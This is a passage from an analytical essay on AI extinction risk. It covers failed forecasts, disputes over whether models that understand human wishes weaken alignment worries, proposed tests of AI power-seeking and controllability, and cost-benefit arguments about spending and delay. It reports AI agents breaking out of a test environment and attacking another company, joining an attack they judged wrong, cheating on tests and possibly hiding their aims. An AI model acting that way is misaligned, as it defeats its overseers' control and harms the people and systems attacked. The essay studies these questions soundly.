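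He also writes in the August essay that chess and Go no longer make sense as tests of intelligence, although people used to consider them supreme ones. There was a good reason to drop chess, because people had assumed that anything able to beat a grandmaster would be clever in general, but the programs that did it were useless at everything else. That reason is much weaker for today's models, because the same systems write software, answer medical questions and prove theorems.

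His standard matters most for recursive self-improvement. He asks what measure of error a machine could have reduced, step by step, to get from Newton's physics to Einstein's. If improving AI takes ideas like Einstein's, people may remain essential. The models did poorly when Epoch AI tested whether they could invent a training method, which fits his view. His standard matters less for whether AI is dangerous, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face found previously unknown security flaws without inventing a new branch of mathematics.

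### Predictions by people who fear AI

People who worry about AI have also made predictions that failed. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. Amodei was one of the model's creators. OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in stages, watched for abuse, and published the full model in November, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

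OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was a false alarm about spam, though sceptics often cite it as an early false alarm about AI doom. OpenAI never suggested that GPT-2 could kill everyone. It also handled the aftermath well, looking for evidence of misuse and changing its decision when it found little. Defending the warning now by pointing to fake news from much better models would be changing what counts as proof, because OpenAI was worried about what people would do with GPT-2.

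Predicted dates have a worse reputation. In 1993 Vernor Vinge predicted that the singularity would come in thirty years, and Klainerman points out that it is now three years late. But Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and that range has a few years left.

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast was already later than the year in the title. By that November he was saying "around 2030". His group's later forecasts, which use slightly different milestones, moved back to 2027. Forecasters are supposed to change their dates in response to new evidence and say so. The group also published its own unflattering check of the scenario.

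A forecaster can still avoid ever being proved wrong by moving the date. Someone might give an event a 50% chance of happening within three years, and renew that forecast every three years. If those estimates are right, the chance of twelve years passing without the event is only about 6%. A forecaster who reaches that point should either admit that the estimates were probably too high or explain what changed.

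Public warnings about AI changed from "extinction" in the 2023 statement to losing control in the letter of July 2026. This can raise another suspicion, that people retreated to disempowerment when extinction proved hard to defend. But Bostrom's 2002 definition and Carlsmith's 2021 calculation already covered outcomes other than extinction. A person does move the goalposts if they claim that AI will kill everybody, hear that a few thousand people would probably survive, and reply that disempowerment is just as bad without lowering their estimated probability of extinction.

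The most serious problem for those who think the risk is realistic is how to interpret good behaviour. They can treat cheating by a model as a sign of danger and still suspect that a model that behaves well may only be hiding its aims. If someone reasons this way about every result, no test could count as evidence against their belief.

It is reasonable, though, to learn much more from a model's bad behaviour than from its good behaviour. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned. A safe model would pass a certain test 95% of the time, and a dangerous one 80% of the time, because it usually recognises the test. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous rises to 50%. If it passes, the chance falls only to about 17%. ARC's designers likewise learned more from failure than from success. But good behaviour is still some evidence of safety, and passing a long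 series of different tests that models can't recognise should provide a lot of reassurance.

### Did models that understand wishes refute the old argument?

The most detailed dispute about whether this side changed what would count as proof began in October 2023, when Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, published "Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument" on the forum LessWrong. He argued that people at MIRI had expected one part of alignment to be much harder than it turned out to be, and hadn't admitted it.

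Barnett's evidence included a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky about a machine that grants wishes. You ask it to get your mother out of a burning building, and it blows the building up, which throws her body clear. If you add that she must be alive, it grants the wish in some other way you didn't want. Yudkowsky argued that a safe wish would have to include everything a person cares about. Barnett replied that GPT-4 could already judge, about as well as most people, whether a proposed outcome was what you meant. Developers could use such judgements to guide other systems, so at least that part of the problem looked close to solved.

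Yudkowsky and others at MIRI answered that they had always expected a powerful AI to understand people but not to care. Earlier writing supports them. In 2013 Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote an essay called "The genie knows, but doesn't care", and a year later Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that an AI might understand what its programmers had meant and still pursue something else.

But Barnett had expected this reply. His claim was that MIRI thought it would be very hard to put human values into a form that developers could use, not that MIRI thought AI would never understand them. He has a good case on that narrower point. Bostrom had worried that an AI might understand human values only once it was powerful enough to resist correction. Instead, models that could judge ordinary moral questions arrived while people could still retrain them or switch them off.

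That was good news, and it should have made people who worried about the problem a little less worried. How much less depends on whether the judge stays reliable when a more capable system is trying to fool it, which GPT-4's answers to ordinary questions can't show. The news didn't refute the central argument, which had always been about what a system cares about. The agents of July 2026 are a fairly clear example, since many recognised that the attack was wrong and joined in anyway.

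### People who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton told the New York Times in May 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or longer, but no longer thought so. He had seen language models do things he hadn't expected so soon, such as explaining why a joke was funny. He had also come to think that digital minds might learn in a better way than brains. Thousands of copies of a model can each learn something different and then share it all at once, whereas people have to teach each other slowly in words.

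Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, shortened his own estimate the same year, from at least several decades to between 5 and 20 years, after ChatGPT surprised him. He also wrote about how hard it is for researchers to accept that their life's work might be harmful.

Both men gave reasons that other people can examine, and both changed their minds against their own interests, since their reputations rested on the technology. But their reasons were about how soon AI might overtake people, and are little help in judging whether such AI would kill anyone. Someone whose estimate was off by decades in 2022 could also be wrong now.

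In the autumn of 2025, a reporter for Quanta Magazine began a feature about mathematics, expecting AI to have a limited effect on the field because the models had seemed unreliable. After months of interviews, the reporter could no longer hold that view. This is a good way to change one's mind, because the reporter looked for evidence without knowing what it would show.

The events of summer 2026 changed the views of some people who already worked on AI safety. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a writer at an organisation in the field says they had put the chance of doom at 5–15%, mostly by feel, and had scoffed at the idea, in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that an AI in a laboratory test would decide to escape. Then OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. The writer now expects serious loss of control unless society responds, but thinks society probably will respond.

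This change of view partly follows the rule, because the writer became less confident after an event they had called ridiculous happened. OpenAI's slowness to notice what its agents were doing also lowered the writer's confidence. The writer's conclusion that the world is "ahead of schedule" compared with *AI 2027* is weaker. It rests on the fact that a model in the scenario first shows it can escape in early 2027, but one early event is poor evidence about the schedule as a whole when measured progress was running behind it. The writer also admits it is hard not to bend facts to fit a gut feeling, and a feeling that changed in one summer could change back after a quiet year.

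### What each side could agree to in advance

Extinction can't settle the argument, because nobody would be left to revise their view. Another year of survival doesn't settle it either, since both sides expect people to survive systems as weak as today's. A useful test has to be about one of the steps that would lead to extinction. Both sides would also have to say beforehand how far each result would move them. Otherwise, they could accept every test in the table and still hold the same views afterwards.

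In July 2026, the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman predicted that within a few years AI would propose insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman calls that prediction irresponsible, so the first row would test which of them is right.

| Question | Would count against sceptics | Would count against the worried |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI invent concepts? | By 2029, mathematicians in several fields are using a definition that an AI proposed | By 2032 they have adopted none, although AI keeps proving famous conjectures |
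| Can AI improve itself? | Without help, AI invents a training method as good as the best recent human one | Time horizons stop growing for two years while companies keep spending more |
| Do more capable systems have worse aims? | Cheating rises with ability despite serious efforts to train it away | Cheating stays close to zero as ability rises, in tests that models can't recognise |
| Do they seek power? | In ordinary commercial use, agents secretly gather access for months | Agents with an impossible task and an easy way to break in almost always report that they are stuck |
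| Can people stop them? | A company finds that its agents have taken over important systems and can't remove them | Inspectors secretly plant misbehaving agents in several companies, and staff find and remove them all within days |

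## Should avoiding extinction come first?

In December 2025 Salvatore Sanfilippo, a programmer who created a popular database and writes as antirez, ended a list of reflections on the year with "The fundamental challenge in AI for the next 20 years is avoiding extinction." He gave no argument for this, and nothing else on his list is about danger. His programming work doesn't make him an authority on human survival, so the claim needs support from elsewhere.

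David Krueger (2026), who researches AI safety at the University of Montreal, writes in a short essay that reducing the risk of extinction "ought to be an overriding priority", because all other efforts to prepare for AI are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. He expects AI to surpass people at everything in about five years unless something changes. He thinks complete disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not, and he wants an international ban on developing more powerful systems.

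Krueger's reason applies equally to an asteroid that would kill everyone, since that would also make other efforts meaningless, but hardly anyone thinks preventing an asteroid strike should come before everything else. The reason also isn't quite true, because a doctor who saves a child's life in 2027 has done something worthwhile even if everyone dies in 2040.

### The missing argument

A better argument has four premises:

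1. Extinction would be a total loss, and nobody could reverse it.
2. Its probability is not negligible.
3. The decisive period is near.
4. Action now can lower the probability.

Few people dispute the first premise. After most disasters, survivors can rebuild, compensate victims and learn from what went wrong. Extinction leaves nobody to do any of this, so people have to act before it happens, with incomplete evidence. The second and third premises depend on whether AI could kill everyone and how soon it might be able to.

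The fourth premise gets the least attention, although the case for putting extinction first depends on it as much as on the others. The priority should depend on how much people can reduce the risk, which may have little to do with how large the risk is. For example, a 5% risk that good policy could halve deserves more effort than a 50% risk that nothing could change. Similarly, someone who thinks extinction is inevitable has no more reason to work on preventing it than someone who thinks it is impossible.

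Even if all four premises are true, they only make avoiding extinction a priority. To put it first, one also has to show that the same effort wouldn't do more good elsewhere. *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a Global Priorities Institute research agenda by a group of philosophers and economists, similarly argues that an accurate account of a threat doesn't settle whether reducing it should be a priority, because people also have to compare it with other causes.

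### Counting only people now alive

Many of the best-known arguments for preventing extinction come from longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's long-term future. They argue that extinction could prevent trillions of future people from ever living. Plenty of people are unmoved by this argument because they don't think someone who never exists has lost anything.

The argument holds even without counting those future people. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a 1% risk of extinction amounts to 82 million expected deaths, more than the roughly 62 million people who die each year from all causes. Lowering the risk from 1% to 0.9% would save 8.2 million lives on average.

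Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make this case in detail in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They think the longtermist argument asks for too much. If losing future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, a government should accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation, and voters would then remove it from office.

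They use ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, the method that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They consider a package of measures against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then runs as follows:

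- Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Because the benefit might come only after ten years, they discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

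The package therefore passes the test, even though the calculation leaves out benefits to foreigners and uses cautious figures throughout. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive.

The result is only partly about AI, because at most $10 billion of the money is for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest is for pandemics. Shulman and Thornley also treat Toby Ord's 10% estimate of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century as the chance that AI kills billions. Correcting this mix-up would lower their estimate of the total risk but wouldn't affect the calculation above, which depends only on the assumed 0.1-point reduction.

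The AI spending is easy to justify by their method. If lowering the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then lowering it by about one in 65,000 is enough to justify spending $10 billion. That spending would cost each American about $3 a year.

### How much to spend

The economist Charles Jones gets a far larger figure. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output while trying to avoid it.

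In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next ten years. He also assumes that money could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending one year's national income would remove half of the removable part. If only people now alive count, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of national income every year for ten years, or about $13,400 per American per year, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%. If people also cared about one future generation as large as the present one, the best share would rise to 29.5%.

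Nobody knows whether money would reduce the risk this effectively. Jones therefore ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, including risks anywhere from 0% to 2%. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of national income, but in a third of the simulations it was zero. This happened when the risk was very low or the money achieved very little. If spending were a fifth as effective as Jones first assumed, none of it would be worthwhile. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York called the paper "admirably bold" but pointed to huge uncertainty about its inputs.

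The figures of $3 and $13,400 a year differ mostly because they measure different things. Shulman and Thornley added up the cost of projects people had already proposed, while Jones calculated what safety would be worth if money could buy it. A government that tried to spend 15.8% of national income on AI safety next year would run out of competent researchers almost immediately. Jones's result is a strong reason to fund every promising project that exists and to train people for more, but it doesn't show that trillions of dollars' worth of useful projects are available to fund.

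### How much risk is prosperity worth?

AI might also make people much richer and healthier, and a government that put extinction first might lose some of those benefits. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones used a model to ask how large a one-time risk of extinction would be worth taking to get them. Without AI, incomes in the model grow by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

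The answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. A second car adds less to most people's lives than the first, and a tenth adds almost nothing. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth taking.

| Value of each doubling of income | AI raises growth to 10% a year | AI makes income unlimited at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
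|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the same as the one before | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half as much as the one before | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter as much as the one before | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones finds the first row unappealing, because if each doubling were worth as much as the last, people should accept any risk short of certain death for unlimited wealth. In the other two rows, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, since people have to be alive to enjoy it. Very poor people have more reason to take the risk than people who already live comfortably, who have a lot to lose and little to gain. Rich and poor countries might therefore reasonably disagree about how fast to develop AI.

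Longer life makes much more difference than wealth to how much extinction risk a person might accept, because extra years don't lose value the way extra wealth does. If AI raised life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, a person might accept more than a one-in-four chance of extinction.

That doesn't mean anyone should take such a chance now. Jones compares using AI with never using it, and says he leaves out the option of waiting until it is safer. A patient with a fatal disease who would accept a 26% risk of dying in an operation should still postpone it if a better surgeon arrives next week, although some patients can't wait that long.

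### What a year's delay would cost

Nick Bostrom takes up the question of waiting in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He points out that 170,000 people die every day and that superintelligence might cure nearly all diseases, including ageing. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If nobody aged, and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, the average would be about 1,400 years. Building superintelligence now rather than never would therefore increase average life expectancy if the risk of extinction, *x*, satisfied

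(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means an *x* below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

But few people want to wait forever, so it is more useful to calculate the effect of a one-year delay. At the present death rate, about 60 million people whom superintelligence could have saved would die in that year. That is 0.7% of everyone alive, so the delay saves lives on balance only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 0.5% should therefore oppose waiting a full year, even if doing so would remove all of the risk. At 5%, the delay would have to remove about a seventh of the risk, and at 50%, less than a sixtieth.

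This sum relies on several assumptions:

- **AI ends nearly all deaths soon after it arrives.** If it prevented only half of them, the break-even point would be just under 0.4 points.
- **Only people now alive count.** Giving equal weight to one future generation of the same size would also lower it to just under 0.4 points.
- **Every death is an equal loss.** This makes sense if everyone who survives gets centuries of healthy life. If AI cured diseases but not ageing, most of those who died during the delay would have had few years left, whereas extinction would take about 40 years from the average person.
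- **The pause itself does no harm.** Bostrom lists many ways it could. Work might move to secret military projects, countries might accuse each other of cheating, or the system for enforcing a ban might grow into a tyranny.

Bostrom's model makes delay look about three times as harmful as it is. The model uses the same death rate at every age, so to get an average of 40 remaining years of life, he has to assume that 2.5% of people die each year. The true figure is about 0.75%, because the world has many young people and few of them die. This difference can reverse the model's advice. If the risk of extinction is 10% and each year of safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk, the first year of delay removes one percentage point. Under Bostrom's formula, waiting is worthwhile only if that year removes at least 2.2 points, so the best choice is to launch immediately. With the true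 death rate, the best choice under the same formula is to wait nearly five years, or slightly less after accounting for the aging of today's population.

Bostrom also considers more complicated cases, in which people care less about the distant future or safety research advances faster at some stages than at others. He thinks safety research will advance fastest once developers have the finished system to study. In most of these cases, the best plan is to develop superintelligence quickly, then pause for a few months or years before putting it to full use, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan depends on developers being able to study a superintelligence safely before they release it, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out during testing and attacked another company.

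Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who thinks AI might kill him before he turns 65, calls Bostrom's position "abhorrent" in *Full speed ahead*. But Bostrom writes that his calculations don't support any particular policy on their own. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he added that he sees counting only people now alive as one part of a more complicated view, and wouldn't endorse it as his overall view.

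His paper is nevertheless a good answer to anyone who assumes that delaying AI does no harm. It gives no reason to oppose safety research that doesn't slow AI down, since that costs money but doesn't lead to deaths. It doesn't clearly count against Krueger's ban, either. If a ban lasted until the risk was gone, people now alive would benefit on average as long as the share of them who died during the ban was smaller than the risk it removed. The ban could therefore last several decades if the risk were 50%, but little more than a year if it were 1%.

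### When a probability is too small to matter

Some people distrust all these calculations because they multiply a small probability by an enormous loss. Suppose someone claims that a brand of pencil has a one-in-a-trillion chance of triggering a disaster that prevents 10²⁰ future lives. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of 100 million lives, more than a 1% risk of extinction from AI gives among people alive today. That is no reason to ban the pencil, because anyone can invent a story like this about anything, and nobody can tell a chance of one in a trillion from one in a trillion trillion.

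Counting only people now alive removes much of the problem, because the loss can't exceed 8.2 billion lives. The pencil would then cause 0.008 expected deaths. But this doesn't settle how small a risk has to be before a government can reasonably ignore it.

American agencies value safety by estimating what people would pay to lower their risk of dying in a given year by about one in 10,000. People do pay for such reductions, for example when they buy smoke alarms. One in 10,000 a year is about one in 1,000 over a decade, which is slightly less than an American's risk of dying in a road accident over the same period. So the objection is no longer persuasive once the risk of extinction reaches roughly one in 1,000 per decade. People already deal with probabilities that large, and only the size of the loss is unusual.

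Most published estimates are above this line. The AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median of 3% by 2100, or about one in 250 per decade. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about one in 2,000 per decade, which is below the line but still 500 times one in a million. At one in a million per decade, the expected number of deaths would be 8,200, about as many as occur worldwide every 70 minutes, and a government could reasonably leave the problem to a few researchers.

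Expensive measures need a larger risk to justify them than cheap ones do. In Jones's main example, spending stops being worthwhile once the risk falls below about 0.3% over the decade, because the money would then buy too little safety. Cheaper or more effective measures could still be worthwhile below that level.

A more serious version of the objection is that it is hard to tell how much any one programme lowers the risk. Spending $10 billion on AI safety is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one in 65,000, but no experiment could detect such a small change, so anyone who wants funding can claim to achieve it. Governments can partly deal with this by funding work whose results people can check, such as testing whether a new method catches agents that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. They would still have to judge how much such results lower the risk of extinction.

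### Present harms and concentrated power

In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan responded to that year's statement on extinction. They accepted that progress in AI might have made a rogue system more likely, but they thought a global priority should be among the most important and urgent problems humanity faces. They also thought that the greatest risks from technology have historically come from the people who control it.

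People who would put present harms first have two good arguments, and neither depends on extinction being unlikely. The first is that work on present harms gets quick feedback. A police force that stops arresting people on a face-recognition match alone can count how many wrongful arrests it prevents, but nobody can tell whether a safety team has prevented an extinction. The second is that the victims of present harms have a claim to justice. A man in jail because of a software error is entitled to his freedom now, however many deaths are expected from something else.

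The idea that avoiding extinction should come first makes more sense as a claim about where the next researcher or the next million dollars would do the most good than as a call to ignore everything else until the risk is gone. If a country spends very little on preventing extinction, another million will probably achieve a lot there. Extra money achieves less as spending grows and the best projects get funded.

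Some people who used to worry mostly about extinction now worry more about a small group using AI to seize lasting control. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), Michelle Hutchinson gives several reasons for the change. Models are better at inferring what people want than many expected. Progress has been slow enough for ambitious people to see what AI could do for them, but perhaps too fast for governments to adapt. The American government also shows less respect for the separation of powers than she had expected. She also suspects that fashion plays a part, since campaigners find it easier to build alliances around a danger that more people believe in.

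Hutchinson still hesitates, because extinction is clearly permanent and few other events are. Dictatorships, for example, often end when the dictator dies, though that may change if AI lets rulers live indefinitely or rule without soldiers who might refuse orders. One commenter pointed out that extinction isn't such a special case, because preventing it this decade changes the distant future only if humanity doesn't die out a few decades later.

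The philosopher William MacAskill replied that if AI disempowers humanity, the species still has a more than 50% chance, perhaps 80%, of surviving past 2100. He also reported that 16 people surveyed at a February 2026 meeting on existential security ranked concentration of power above the risk from misaligned AI, though a survey of 16 volunteers can't settle the matter. His better argument was that people in his field already put perhaps 10 to 100 times as much money and labour into safety from misaligned AI as into concentration of power, so an extra person might achieve more by working on the latter.

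Many measures reduce the risk of both extinction and dictatorship. Protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, for example, would make it easier to discover either executives plotting to seize power or a model that hides its aims. A worldwide ban is less suited to preventing both, because a would-be dictator could take over the powers used to enforce it. Someone who thinks dictatorship is more likely than extinction therefore has a good reason to prefer narrower rules.

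### Improving the future instead of securing it

MacAskill has also argued that even people who care about the distant future may put too much emphasis on survival. His essay *Introducing Better Futures* (Forethought, 2025) illustrates this with numbers close to his own views. If humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding extinction and permanent disempowerment this century, and the future in that case will be only 10% as good as it could be, the expected value is 8% of the best possible future.

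Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and surviving futures are on average 10% as good as the best possible future. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best. Removing all the danger of extinction would raise this to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Improving surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% of the best would achieve as much as removing the danger completely.

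MacAskill acknowledges the weak point in this argument, which is that improving the distant future is probably harder than preventing a catastrophe. He suggests starting with work such as keeping power from concentrating and giving advanced AI good values, but he claims only that this work is comparable in importance to preventing catastrophe. Comparing the value of solving each problem completely is also misleading if people can solve a tenth of one and almost none of the other. By his numbers, removing a tenth of the danger is worth as much as improving surviving futures from 10% to 10.25% of the best. It is hard to be sure that any particular policy would achieve even that small improvement and still matter in a thousand years.

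MacAskill's case also depends much more on future generations than the case for preventing extinction does. He thinks a world with today's worst problems solved might still be far worse than the best future people could reach. But most people now alive would be delighted to live in a world with those problems solved, and would lose far more by dying than by missing something better that they can't yet imagine. And if people survive and stay free, they can keep improving the world later. MacAskill's strongest reply is that they may not be able to, because whoever controls the first superintelligence could lock in the world's values and institutions for a very long time.
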